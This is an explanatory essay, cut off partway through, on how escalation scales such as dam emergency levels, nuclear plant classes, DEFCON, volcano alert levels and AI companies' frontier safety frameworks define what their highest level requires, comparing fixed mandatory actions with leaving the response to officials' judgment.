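# What the highest level of an alert scale or AI risk scale should require

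## How an escalation scale works and what its highest level can contain

An escalation scale is an ordered set of levels, fixed in advance, that an authority moves through as danger or readiness rises. Dam owners, nuclear plant operators, volcano observatories, armed forces and health agencies all use them, and companies that build the most advanced AI models have published their own since September 2023. The lower levels are similar across fields and involve steps such as closer monitoring and notifying people. The scales differ at the highest level, where some require a specific action, some describe the danger and leave the response to officials, and some let an activity continue only if whoever runs it can justify continuing.

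### The parts of a scale

Dams make a good first example because one short document covers every part of an escalation scale. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (2013) recommends four levels for dam owners' emergency plans. "High flow" means the river is flooding but the dam is sound. "Non-failure" covers events that will not cause the dam to fail on their own, such as a faulty gate. "Potential failure" means conditions are developing that could destroy the dam, but there is still time to act. "Imminent failure" means "time has run out".

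Each level has a trigger, the condition that must hold before anyone declares that level. In FEMA's sample table for seepage, a new wet area near the dam is a non-failure event, cloudy or increasing seepage is a potential failure, and seepage above a certain number of gallons per minute is an imminent failure. The table leaves the number blank for each dam's owner to fill in. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages many of the large dams in the American West, calls its triggers "initiating conditions". Its *Emergency Action Planning for Water Impoundment Structures* (2024) requires staff to write them together with the local agencies that would have to carry out an evacuation.

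A trigger can be a measurement, such as the temperature at a reactor core's exit, or an event, such as a fire or an earthquake. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses both for nuclear plants. According to its *Classification, Assessment and Prognosis During Nuclear Power Plant Emergencies* (2024), the threshold for either should let staff declare the right level "promptly, and with a minimum of effort".

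The owner makes that declaration at a dam, and the utility's staff make it at an American nuclear plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the staff 15 minutes from the first indications to classify the event and declare it, then another 15 to notify the state and the county.

Once someone declares a level, the scale may require a named action, which is a specific step written down beforehand. Or it may leave discretion, which is the freedom of a named person or body to choose the response. The person who declares the level is often not the one who acts. FEMA has the dam owner set the level and try to save the dam, but tells owners not to "assume or usurp" the government's responsibility for evacuating people.

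The last part is the stand-down rule, the condition under which the level comes down and its actions end. FEMA splits this decision too. The dam's owner, usually with engineers, determines that the dam is stable, and the emergency authorities decide, possibly on a different day, when the evacuation is over.

### Describing a hazard, setting readiness, ordering a response

Scales with all these parts can serve different purposes, and some only describe a hazard. Governments use INES, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, to rate nuclear events in retrospect and explain to the public how serious they were. The IAEA's *The INES Scale* warns against basing emergency decisions on the rating, which doesn't fully account for weather, population density or how easily people could leave. Many volcano alert levels are also descriptive. In IAVCEI's *VALID*, a database of 92 such systems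 in 32 countries, only about 29% are linked to evacuations, closures or land-use limits.

The levels of other scales are instructions to responders about how ready to be, and the public may notice nothing. DEFCON, the alert scale of the US armed forces, is a well-known example. The middle levels of the American nuclear scale work the same way. In the NRC's *Emergency Classification*, an "alert" ensures that emergency staff are available, and a "site area emergency" puts the people who would carry out an evacuation of the neighbourhood at their posts, but residents don't have to leave home yet.

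A third function of a scale is to trigger a response. According to the NRC, declaring a "general emergency", the top class on the nuclear scale, "initiates predetermined protective actions for the public". Under the IAEA's version, each response organisation likewise settles its arrangements for each class in advance. A single scale can therefore set readiness at its lower levels and trigger a response at its highest.

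A scale can also lose one of its functions. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, the World Health Organization kept its global pandemic phases as a description of the spread of a virus but "clearly uncoupled" them from what each country decides to do, in the words of its *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017). Decoupling is the general name for keeping the level that describes the danger separate from the decision on what to do about it.

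### Why the last level is a special case

If a dam owner does too little at "potential failure", the next declaration can make up for it, but no declaration follows "imminent failure" to correct a weak response. FEMA's guidance compensates by allowing the authorities to plan their evacuation as if the dam had already failed, since nobody can usually tell how long a breach will take.

People also have the least experience with the highest level. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical, the highest level of its own scale, in *Path to Astra*, a post of September 1, 2026. Organisations try to make up for the lack of practice with rehearsals. The Bureau of Reclamation requires a four-year exercise cycle for its dams, alternating between a tabletop discussion and a more realistic exercise in real time. Even the realistic exercise usually only simulates the movement of people and equipment, so an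 office can complete all its required training without ever having evacuated a street.

Responses at the highest level can also do the most harm, so an order to evacuate can be wrong even in a real emergency. The IAEA warns that evacuation can cause severe stress, road accidents and casualties among frail people, even without any radiation. It doubts that evacuation is justified when a release is about to start and is expected to end within a few hours, especially in bad weather or when roads are damaged. In that situation, it advises against moving hospitals, nursing homes and schools. It also estimates that authorities need about ten hours to carry out the first steps of an evacuation successfully.

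The lack of any later step is a reason to respond forcefully at the highest level, but the costs and the lack of practice are reasons to have someone look at the circumstances first.

### One dam and three wordings

An imaginary earth dam stands above a valley of 4,000 people. If it broke, the water would reach the first houses in 30 minutes. The dam's plan has three alert levels, with triggers modeled on FEMA's sample table but using made-up numbers. Level 1 is for any new seepage, Level 2 is for cloudy or increasing seepage, and Level 3 is for seepage of more than 200 gallons a minute. Cloudy seepage can mean that the water is carrying soil out from inside the dam. These are the readings from one rainy night.

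| Time | Seepage at the foot of the dam | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | New, 40 gallons a minute, clear | 1 |
| 00:30 | 90 gallons a minute, cloudy | 2 |
| 02:10 | 210 gallons a minute, cloudy | 3 |
| 03:05 | 205 gallons a minute, still cloudy; reservoir down by a foot | 3 |
| 06:00 | 110 gallons a minute, clear | Under review |

When an operator checks the gauge and declares Level 3, the response depends on what the plan specifies for that level.

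Suppose the highest level of a plan requires evacuating the valley when a gauge reaches 200 gallons. The operator decides only whether to believe the gauge. Once the sirens go off, the county's emergency manager picks the roads and opens the shelters, but she doesn't decide whether people leave. The people who wrote "200 gallons" into the plan decided that years ago, without knowing about today's rain. The nursing home must evacuate too, because the plan makes no exception for it.

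Now suppose the plan defines Level 3 only as "failure is likely". The operator makes the same declaration from the same reading and phones the county, but this time the emergency manager has full discretion over what to do. She can evacuate the valley, evacuate only the streets by the river, or wait for an engineer to inspect the seepage. She can take into account that one of the two roads out is under water. The scale is decoupled because Level 3 specifies only how bad the dam's condition is. If she waits and the dam fails, she has not broken any rule of the scale. FEMA's actual arrangement is close to this.

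The remaining version is "the operator must show within an hour why evacuation is unnecessary", which gives the operator until 03:10. A real plan would also have to say who judges the answer and what happens if it is poor or late. Suppose the emergency manager judges it, and the valley is evacuated unless she is satisfied. At 03:05 the operator's engineers report that the flow has stopped rising and the reservoir is falling. But the water is still cloudy, so they cannot show that the dam is safe, and at 03:10 she orders everyone out. Nobody has shown that the dam is going to fail either, so under "failure is likely" the same evidence might well have led to no evacuation. The outcomes differ because this version requires the operator to show that evacuation is unnecessary, while the other requires someone to show that failure is likely.

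By 06:00 the flow is down and the dam is standing, so any evacuation looks like a mistake in hindsight. If the dam had instead failed at 02:50, with water reaching the first houses by 03:20, residents would have had 70 minutes of warning under "evacuate the valley". Under the one-hour rule they would have had 30, because the operator's case would have been refuted only when the dam failed. Under "failure is likely" they would have had between 30 and 70 minutes, depending on how soon the manager decided. Allowing an hour for argument is a good idea only when the danger leaves that much time.

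All three wordings are silent on when people may go home. Each would need a stand-down rule beside it.

### Frontier safety frameworks and capability thresholds

AI companies write their scales into frontier safety frameworks, published policies that state which model capabilities call for which safeguards. An update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, and that many of the measures in them are voluntary. Of the 12 policies that the evaluation group METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine set capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting its development.

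A capability threshold is a described ability that triggers a level once an AI model has it. Under one threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model reaches High if it can give a novice enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

The gauge at the dam measures damage that has already begun. AI tiers mostly measure what a model could do, and the reason is largely one of timing. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as a product,

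E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. They then scale the harm that AI adds by how freely the company releases the model. Most of these quantities depend on people outside the company, and nobody can observe them until the model is in use. By then it may be too late to act on them, above all if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, since anyone can copy those and strip out the safety measures. A company can test a model's abilities before any of this happens. In this respect a capability threshold resembles a limit on how much water a dam may hold more than it resembles a seepage gauge.

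Companies define their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind words its cyber threshold in terms of harm, as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This still requires a forecast, but of harm, and Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Regulators have leaned towards capabilities. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, companies should define their risk tiers by model capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

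People disagree about what the highest level of a scale should require. Some think it should specify in advance what must be done, because people under pressure put off costly steps. Others think it should state the danger as accurately as possible and leave the response to officials who can see the circumstances. A third group thinks anyone who wants to proceed should first have to show evidence that it is safe to someone with the power to refuse.

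## The case for naming mandatory actions in advance

There are four main arguments for fixing the steps in advance. Prepared steps are faster than improvised ones. Many units can act together only if each knows what the others will do. People under pressure argue about whatever is still undecided. And someone who sincerely plans to stop at a certain point may no longer want to on reaching it.

Some scales name a level after the action it orders, as Japan does with its top volcano level, "Evacuate". The best-documented military example is DEFCON, whose designers cared mostly about speed and coordination.

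### DEFCON and its five levels

Until 1959 each major American military command had its own alert conditions. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command for air defence, wrote in its official history of that year that this "could have resulted in great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, approved a uniform system on August 25, 1959, and it took effect on November 1. The Air & Space article *These are the steps to follow right before you hear "Incoming!"* traces the change to communication mix-ups in a joint air-defence exercise called Top Hand.

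The memo "Readiness Conditions Uniform", quoted in The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), gave two reasons for a uniform system. It would give commands "timely, accurate and clear direction", and it would let headquarters see more quickly how ready each command was. The memo defined each level only as a general posture, leaving the commands to work out what their people would do.

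The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, did this with checklists. The National Security Archive's *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019) describes a declassified September 1964 checklist that a reconnaissance and missile wing used at Forbes Air Force Base in Kansas.

| Level and exercise name | Joint Chiefs' definition, 1959 | SAC's steps, 1964 |
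|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5, "Fade Out" | Normal readiness, sustainable indefinitely | Normal peacetime conditions |
| DEFCON 4, "Double Take" | Closer intelligence watch | More intelligence work and tighter security |
| DEFCON 3, "Round House" | Some forces above normal readiness | Battle staffs assemble and prepare to disperse aircraft; flights stay within four hours of base; crews ready idle missiles on a 24-hour schedule; an airborne command post takes off |
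| DEFCON 2, "Fast Pace" | A further increase, short of the maximum | Everyone returns from leave; nearly all routine flying stops; bomber crews receive folders with their routes and targets |
| DEFCON 1, "Cocked Pistol" | "The highest state of preparedness to execute war plans" | Bomber crews board, start their engines, shut them down and wait on board; missile crews take their places at the launch consoles |

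Strategic Air Command (SAC) spent many years at DEFCON 4, so its everyday state was already one step above the lowest level. It also had a variant of the highest level, DEFCON 1M, in which crews ran the missile countdown to the last point at which they could hold it.

Two emergency conditions exist alongside the five DEFCON levels. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*, a "defense emergency" means that a commander has confirmed a major attack on US forces overseas or on allied forces, or any open attack on the United States itself. NORAD's commander declares an "air defense emergency" when an air or missile attack on the continental United States, Canada or US installations in Greenland is probable, imminent or under way. The DEFCON levels describe how ready forces are, and a fixed rule ties the highest level to these events. During an emergency condition,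 all other forces go to DEFCON 1 without an official having to decide that separately.

### The order to fire is separate

At DEFCON 1, bomber crews sat in parked aircraft with the engines off, and the alert level itself did not order them to take off. The 1964 checklist required SAC's commanders to be able to keep crews in that state "for an indefinite period of time".

SAC used two families of coded messages to separate preparation from attack. "Blue Dot" messages covered preparations, including every change of DEFCON, while "Red Dot" messages covered launch and attack. The first Red Dot message only sent the bombers to a point where they would circle and wait. They could not fly on to their targets without a further message, Red Dot 4.

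That last order had to come from the US National Command Authorities, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) defined in their emergency procedures as only the president and the secretary of defense, or their authorised alternates and successors. The highest level of the scale therefore fixes in advance how forces prepare, but leaves the decision to use them with the president.

The separation had exceptions. If SAC launched its alert bombers towards their waiting points, the launch itself put the command at DEFCON 1. One Blue Dot message also concerned a change involving SAC's commander under "pre-delegation" arrangements, which suggests that planners had arranged in advance for some authority to pass down the chain of command.

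### Speed and coordination

In 1960, the US Strategic Air Command aimed to have 30% of its aircraft able to take off within 30 minutes of a warning. The limit fell to 15 minutes after the Soviet Union deployed ballistic missiles. A commander with 15 minutes hardly has time to write a plan before carrying it out.

Getting permission also takes time, and governments can grant it in advance. Under an agreement that took effect in June 1959, American interceptors carrying nuclear air-to-air rockets could enter Canadian airspace whenever NORAD's commander declared "air defense readiness", a condition that NORAD matched to DEFCON 1. The two governments put this in writing so that nobody would have to call Ottawa for permission while Soviet bombers were approaching. NORAD also wanted permission to launch nuclear-capable interceptors in Alaska at a lower level of alert, because the reaction time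 there was short. The Joint Chiefs agreed in December 1959.

Naming mandatory actions in advance also helps units coordinate. Even when there is plenty of time, each commander's good judgment may not be enough to make a joint plan work. In a crisis, the wing at Forbes was to move 11 reconnaissance aircraft to a base in Missouri. If war came, three would fly to the Far East and eight to Europe, meeting tankers on the way at set times, while the wing's missile squadron launched nine missiles. The Joint Chiefs set reference hours to keep all US forces on one timetable. If the wing's commander waited an hour for better weather, he might be right about the weather, but his aircraft would miss their tankers, and other units were relying on the information those aircraft would collect.

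This argument is much weaker when one organisation is deciding about one thing. An AI company with a single dangerous model has to coordinate its researchers, its security staff and the people who run its products, which is a much smaller job than SAC's. The company might need a detailed timetable if several companies had to stop at once.

The Joint Chiefs standardised the meaning of each level, so that a general in Germany and an admiral in Hawaii would understand "DEFCON 3" the same way. Even with a common scale, levels can differ between services, commands and individual bases, according to The Aviationist.

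### The alerts of 1962 and 1973

Defense Secretary Thomas Gates ordered the first DEFCON alert in May 1960, after a summit in Paris collapsed over an American spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down. He called the move from DEFCON 4 to 3 "prudent" (Burr and Kimball, *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, 2022).

The most dangerous alert came during the Cuban missile crisis. The National Security Archive holds a copy of a declassified memo from October 22, 1962, the day President Kennedy told the public about the Soviet missiles. It lists the steps for that afternoon. Strategic Air Command (SAC) was to put bombers in the air from noon and bring its forces towards maximum readiness, and all commands were to go to DEFCON 3. SAC's commander had discretion over dispersing bombers to other airfields. The memo's author expected the dispersal to draw no particular comment, because SAC practised it regularly.

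Within two days SAC was at DEFCON 2 for the first time. Most other commands, though not the US Air Forces in Europe, stayed at DEFCON 3. SAC readied 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles for launch and kept 65 B-52s in the air at all times. Kennedy meanwhile chose a naval blockade and negotiated a settlement. The alert gave him forces that could attack at short notice but didn't commit him to using them.

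The commands also lowered their alert levels separately. In a memo of November 28, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) noted that commands were now authorised to return to DEFCON 5 "except where specific situations dictate otherwise".

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might send troops to enforce a ceasefire. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger put US forces at DEFCON 3 in the early hours of October 25. President Nixon, in the middle of the Watergate scandal, apparently took no part in the decision. Strategic Air Command returned to normal the next day, and most of the European Command did so on October 31. The Sixth Fleet, in the Mediterranean, did not return to normal until November 17.

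Burr and Kimball think that Brezhnev was bluffing and that Kissinger and his colleagues overreacted. If so, the prepared steps worked as intended, but officials used them to carry out a poor decision. The steps let a few officials raise the readiness of forces around the world overnight, but did not help them decide whether to do so.

Word of the alert also spread quickly from military units to the press, which Kissinger had not expected (Burr, 2009), and *The New York Times* soon explained the five levels to its readers. Thousands of people had to do something different that night, and some of them talked. This visibility is an advantage of mandatory steps, since outsiders can check whether an organisation has cancelled leave much more easily than whether it is taking a danger seriously.

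As far as the public knows, US forces have never been at DEFCON 1, so the historical evidence for fixed actions comes from the levels below it. Plans and exercises are the only indication of how well the actions required at DEFCON 1 would work.

### The same split at a nuclear plant

American nuclear plants have a civilian version of this arrangement. In all four of the NRC's emergency classes, a plant has 15 minutes to declare an emergency and another 15 to notify the state and the county. It must then notify the NRC immediately, and no later than an hour after the declaration.

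In a general emergency, the highest class, the plant's staff must also recommend what the public should do, such as evacuating the areas closest to the plant or staying indoors. They follow a procedure written beforehand, which uses the condition of the plant and the wind direction. State or local officials then decide whether to give the order.

As with DEFCON, the operators have fixed steps to follow, and someone with political authority makes the final decision. But an official who receives a recommendation to evacuate has to accept or reject it, while one who hears only that a reactor is in trouble can wait for more information without seeming to decide anything. The deadlines are also easy to enforce, because an inspector can compare the time of the declaration with the time of the call.

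### Pressure and the later self

If a plan requires only "appropriate measures", everyone who would lose from a measure has a reason to question it. The head of sales can ask whether a full shutdown is appropriate, an engineer can propose a partial one, and a lawyer can ask for another day. Each suggestion may be reasonable, but the danger continues while people discuss it. With a written list of mandatory actions, they only have to decide whether the trigger has been met, because they have already agreed on what to do at a time when nobody was tired or frightened.

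The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, makes a related case for "if-then" rules. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls them particularly valuable for risks that have not yet appeared, because they create concrete conditions for stepping up safety and security measures.

The commitment argument applies even to calm people with good information. Imagine that a company will learn in June whether its new model has reached the highest tier. Stopping would cause a loss of 6 in June, in whatever units the directors use, and would prevent an expected harm of 10 in December. Like many people, the directors give full weight to what happens now and only half to anything later.

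In January the cost of stopping and the harm it would prevent both lie in the future, so the directors count each at half. Stopping costs 3 and prevents 5, and they sincerely resolve to stop. In June the cost is immediate and counts in full, while the harm still counts for half. Stopping now costs 6 and prevents 5, so they carry on, even though they have learned nothing new about the model.

In general, let C be the cost in the first period, B the harm avoided in the second, and β the weight, between 0 and 1, that people give to anything that isn't immediate. Ahead of time they prefer to stop if βB > βC, which is the same as B > C. On the day they stop only if βB > C. They will therefore abandon their own plan whenever

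βB < C < B.

This happens for any cost between 5 and 10 when the harm is 10 and the weight is one half. Economists call this pattern time inconsistency.

A rule helps if breaking it carries a large enough penalty. Suppose the directors would face a penalty p for carrying on in June. They now stop if βB + p > C, so any penalty above 1 is enough to keep them to their January plan, even if it is much smaller than the harm. But if they can delete the rule in June without penalty, p is zero and the rule has no effect. OpenAI's "halt" clause for Critical models and Anthropic's former promise to pause were both attempts to decide in advance, and the effectiveness of such a clause depends largely on p.

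The way a company measures risk can also weaken the commitment. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a fixed historical standard from a "marginal" one, which counts only the risk that a model adds to what already exists. It acknowledges that fixed standards are clearer and more consistent, but warns that they could handicap development, depending on what other developers do. Under a marginal standard, every dangerous model that a competitor releases makes the company's own model look less dangerous, so B in the example shrinks even though the rule stays the same.

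People also change their minds for good reasons. If tests in June show that the expected harm is 4 rather than 10, even directors who give the future full weight should carry on, but a rigid rule would make them stop. Binding itself in advance makes sense for a company when it is more likely to be tempted later than to be better informed. At the highest tier both are likely, because a company most wants to sell its most capable model and has the least experience with it.

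### Meta's rule for its critical tier

Meta used to have an explicit stop rule. It wrote in its *Frontier AI Framework* that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical tier and nobody could mitigate the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted Meta among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

In April 2026, Meta announced a replacement for its earlier framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta had promised in the earlier framework to stop development, but in the corresponding sentence of the current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, it promises only "the measures outlined in Table 1". That table's heading for a critical model is "Develop with Mitigations". Meta will deploy such a model only if tested mitigations reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", the bottom tier, and will continue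 developing it only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

The change is smaller than the heading makes it sound. Later in the document, Meta applies the stricter "moderate or lower" test to development as well. It also admits that the necessary restrictions on access to a critical model's weights are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development needs a larger team, so some kind of stop would probably follow in practice. The old rule was conditional too, since it applied only if mitigation failed.

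Staff can follow an order to "stop" without deciding anything else, but "within acceptable levels" requires someone to judge which levels are acceptable. Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk assign the tier, and either of them can approve deployment. The rule has moved from an order towards a condition, and Meta itself decides whether it has met that condition.

The critical tier includes one measure that resembles SAC's preparations, tighter control over who can access the model's weights. Meta promises this only as far as it is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification that does not appear in the high tier, one level below. A supporter of mandatory actions would expect the critical tier to have the firmer wording.

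### Situations nobody foresaw

People can list mandatory actions only for emergencies they can imagine. SAC's planners imagined a nuclear war with the Soviet Union in detail, including the tankers. Meta concedes in a footnote that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat and that there may always be "unknown unknowns". A mandatory step that suits the expected emergency may be useless or harmful in a different one, and this problem gets worse the more strictly people must follow the list.

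The US military has used DEFCON in situations of this kind. US forces in South Korea went to DEFCON 3 in August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two US officers with axes at Panmunjom, on the border between the two countries. On September 11, 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered the military to DEFCON 3 after terrorists flew hijacked airliners into buildings. The Joint Chiefs had created the scale for a very different kind of attack, though the checklists may have changed by then.

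Even so, much of what SAC listed for DEFCON 3 and 2 would have been sensible on those days too. Recalling people from leave, guarding bases and staffing command posts are useful in almost any emergency, and commanders can reverse them afterwards. But the order to attack depends on who the enemy is and what they have done, and nobody can take it back. Those who favour fixed actions can therefore insist on a list of preparations while accepting that no list should contain the final decision.

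Preparations carry their own risks. The US Strategic Air Command kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air as a routine precaution until January 1968, when one crashed near Thule in Greenland, and then ended the practice. An opponent may also mistake preparation for the start of an attack. The Soviet Union raised its own nuclear alert levels in 1962, although not as far as the United States did.

An unforeseen risk can also be a trigger. Meta's definition of a critical model covers "novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". Meta could write this without knowing what the risk would be, because it only had to decide what to do if its own methods failed.

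Whether a halt in AI development is a preparation or a final decision depends on what can be undone. With bombers, the irreversible act is the attack, so the alert scale requires crews to get ready for it and then wait. With an AI model, the irreversible act is publishing the weights. A company that has only paused development can resume the next day, so by that standard a pause belongs on the list of mandatory steps. But a company that pauses for three months while its competitors continue can't recover the lost time, which makes a pause more like evacuating a town than like waiting in a parked aircraft.

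## The case for describing the danger and leaving the response to judgment

Many volcanologists want an alert level to describe the danger accurately and leave the response to officials who know the place, because a volcano threatens each village on its slopes differently. Fixed actions suit military forces that have to move together. Volcanologists have argued at length about whether alert levels should prescribe actions, partly because different countries already use opposite designs.

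### How volcano alert levels developed

Early scales recommended actions. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) traces the idea to Mount St. Helens in Washington State, where scientists accurately warned of 19 of 21 explosions between 1980 and 1986, up to three weeks ahead. In 1985 the United Nations Disaster Relief Organisation published a model scale that gave each stage an approximate timescale and a recommended response for disaster managers. But St. Helens was unusually regular in those years, and scientists at other volcanoes could seldom make predictions that precise.

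A simpler design came from aviation. In December 1989 a Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines during an eruption of Redoubt, a volcano in Alaska. It glided down 4 kilometres before the crew restarted the engines, about 1 kilometre above the nearby peaks. The scientist in charge of the new Alaska Volcano Observatory wanted a simple way to tell airlines what Redoubt was doing, and proposed a four-colour code at a staff meeting. Specialists in earthquakes, ash and mudflows expanded it to a matrix of six rows and six columns. After the meeting the observatory went back to the four colours, which the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted in 2005.

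American observatories now use the colours for pilots and a separate set of words (Normal, Advisory, Watch and Warning) for people on the ground. The two ratings can differ for the same eruption. The US Geological Survey (USGS) rates a major lava eruption with hardly any ash as Warning on the ground but only Orange for aircraft. It rates an ash plume that drifts into air routes but drops little on towns as Watch on the ground and Red for aircraft.

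### The highest level in four countries

| Country | Highest level | Official meaning | Who orders an evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Warning | "Hazardous eruption is imminent, underway, or suspected" | Civil authorities |
| New Zealand | 5 | "Major volcanic eruption", with hazards "on and beyond volcano" | Civil authorities |
| Japan | 5, "Evacuate" | People must leave dangerous residential areas | Local government, under a plan agreed beforehand |
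| Indonesia | IV | The highest danger, with recommendations for each hazard zone | Local government, on the Geological Agency's recommendation |

The American wording comes from a USGS fact sheet (2006), and the Alaska Volcano Observatory still uses it in *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes*. Neither the American nor the New Zealand scale includes advice on how to respond. Scientists in both countries put such information in separate notices, according to Potter, Scott and colleagues (2017) in *Challenges and Benefits of Standardising Early Warning Systems*.

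GeoNet, New Zealand's national monitoring programme for geological hazards, publishes a scale that compares all the country's volcanoes by the size of their eruptions. Level 5 is for something like the 1886 eruption of Tarawera. In *Communicating the status of volcanic activity*, Potter, Jolly and colleagues (2014) expect that the volcanic field under Auckland, a city of 1.4 million people, will probably never reach level 5. A mid-sized eruption in the middle of Auckland could therefore force a huge evacuation at level 3 or 4, while a level 5 eruption on a remote island might require none.

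Japan names its volcanic alert levels after what people should do. On the Japan National Tourism Organization's *Volcanic Warning / Eruption Alert Map*, level 2 is "Do not approach the crater" and level 4 is "Evacuation of the elderly, etc." An evacuation order at level 5, the highest, can still cover a small area. In July 2022 the Japan Meteorological Agency declared level 5 after an explosion at Sakurajima threw volcanic bombs about 2.5 kilometres from the crater. The warning covered only parts of two neighbourhoods within 3 kilometres of the craters, according to This is Japan's *Sakurajima evacuation alert level 5 (evacuation) raised*.

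In Indonesia, the highest alert level usually comes with an evacuation. When the authorities raised Lewotobi Laki-Laki to the top level in February 2025, they widened the exclusion zone and ordered half a dozen villages to leave before a possible eruption, according to The Jakarta Post's *villages told to evacuate as volcano alert hits highest level* (2025). After Semeru erupted in November 2025, the authorities declared level IV, evacuated nearby residents and told the public to stay at least 8 kilometres away, according to OSAC (2025), a US State Department security service. But the scientists who set the level don't order the evacuation. *BNPB Urges Regional Gov't to Raise Alertness Following Anak Krakatau Eruption* (2022), from Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat, shows the usual process, in which residents wait for the local government, which acts on the Geological Agency's recommendation.

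Most countries' scales are closer to the American design. Only about 27 of the 92 systems in the VALID database (29%) have links to evacuations, closures or land-use limits. Some of these tie each level to zones on a map, according to IAVCEI, the international association of volcanologists. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, for example, the level determines who may enter each zone. The database counts only formal links, so it can't show how often officials in the other 65 or so systems act in response to a new level.

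### The right response depends on the place

Costs explain much of the preference for local judgment. In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* (2017), the Italian volcanologist Paolo Papale describes a rule that his colleagues Marzocchi and Woo worked out for evacuations. Let p be the probability of an eruption, C the cost of evacuating, and L the loss if the eruption comes and nobody has left. Evacuation is worth its cost when pL > C, or

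p > C/L.

Suppose two villages of the same size sit under one volcano, and each costs 1 unit to evacuate. An eruption would send mudflows through the village by the river, for a loss of 50, but would only drop ash on the village on the ridge, for a loss of 4. Evacuation is therefore worthwhile when the chance of an eruption is above 1/50, or 2%, for the river village and above 1/4, or 25%, for the ridge village. If volcanologists put the chance at 10%, the people by the river should leave and those on the ridge should stay. An alert level that prescribed one action for the whole volcano would be wrong for one of the villages.

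The rule assumes that leaving in time prevents the entire loss, and that someone can put a number on deaths, which Papale admits is difficult. He also describes a method by Bebbington and Zitikis that accounts for how long an evacuation takes and how the odds of an eruption change in the meantime. For the 1631 eruption of Vesuvius, their method gave a threshold 13% lower than the simple rule's and would have brought the evacuation forward by six days.

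A country can make these calculations locally and still have fixed actions for each level. In Japan, councils of local officials, volcanologists and others agree for each volcano on likely eruptions, hazard maps and who leaves at which level. Takagi and Yamasato, in *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities*, think this has largely solved the problem of turning a level into a response. This system answers the objection about the two villages, because a council can give each its own instructions, but the council still needs a usable trigger.

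### Too few eruptions to write a rule

Japan's triggers for volcanic alert levels are based on little evidence. Takagi and Yamasato give the example of a volcano that has erupted three times, after daily earthquake counts peaked at 60, 70 and 30. The agency would set the trigger for level 2 at 30, to be safe. If the same volcano once had 40 earthquakes in a day without erupting, the agency knows in advance that this trigger will produce false alarms. About half the volcanoes with alert levels have no observed eruption, so for those the agency uses figures from a similar volcano or the most abnormal reading on record.

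Missed eruptions are worse. Before Mount Ontake erupted in 2014, killing 63 people, the warning signs were weaker than before its 2007 eruption, and the agency left the level at 1. The agency then reviewed and published its criteria for every volcano, and it now changes levels strictly by them. In August 2019 Mount Asama erupted twice without its usual warning signs, and the level was still at 1 when the first eruption came. The agency rewrote that volcano's criteria in 2024, again to allow for a kind of eruption that had already happened.

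Leaving the response open doesn't remove this difficulty. White Island in New Zealand was at level 2 when it erupted in December 2019 with tourists on it, killing 22 people. The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* describes how the authorities lowered the level that week even though their own scientists thought another such eruption was increasingly likely. The level was correct by its own definition, since GNS Science (2024), the institute that sets it, says it reflects current activity and is "not a forecast of future activity". But a tour operator needs to know what will happen in the next few hours, and a description of the present may be a poor guide to that.

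### Who may order people from their homes

A volcanologist can estimate how likely an eruption is, but was not elected to decide whether a town should close its port for a month. Papale considers every such decision political and thinks whoever makes it needs a mandate from society. In New Zealand, a written agreement between GNS Science and the civil defence ministry sets out this division of responsibility. Potter and colleagues concluded from it that a scale based on evacuation areas would not suit the country as long as scientists set the alert level.

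Officials also know things that volcanologists don't, such as which bridge is closed and how many ambulances are free. And scientists who start giving public advice can be blamed for it. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances to residents. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014.

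Separating the roles also protects the description of the danger. At Meta, either of the two executives who assign a model's risk tier can approve its deployment. Someone who wants to release a model has a reason to favor a lower tier, while a volcanologist who has no say over evacuations has less reason to understate the danger. Fearnley investigated how well this protection works in practice.

### What scientists weigh when they set a level

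Carina Fearnley interviewed staff at the five American volcano observatories between 2007 and 2009. Official policy was that an alert level should depend only on what the volcano was doing, but she describes a different practice in her thesis, *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (2011), and in a later article, *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level* (2013).

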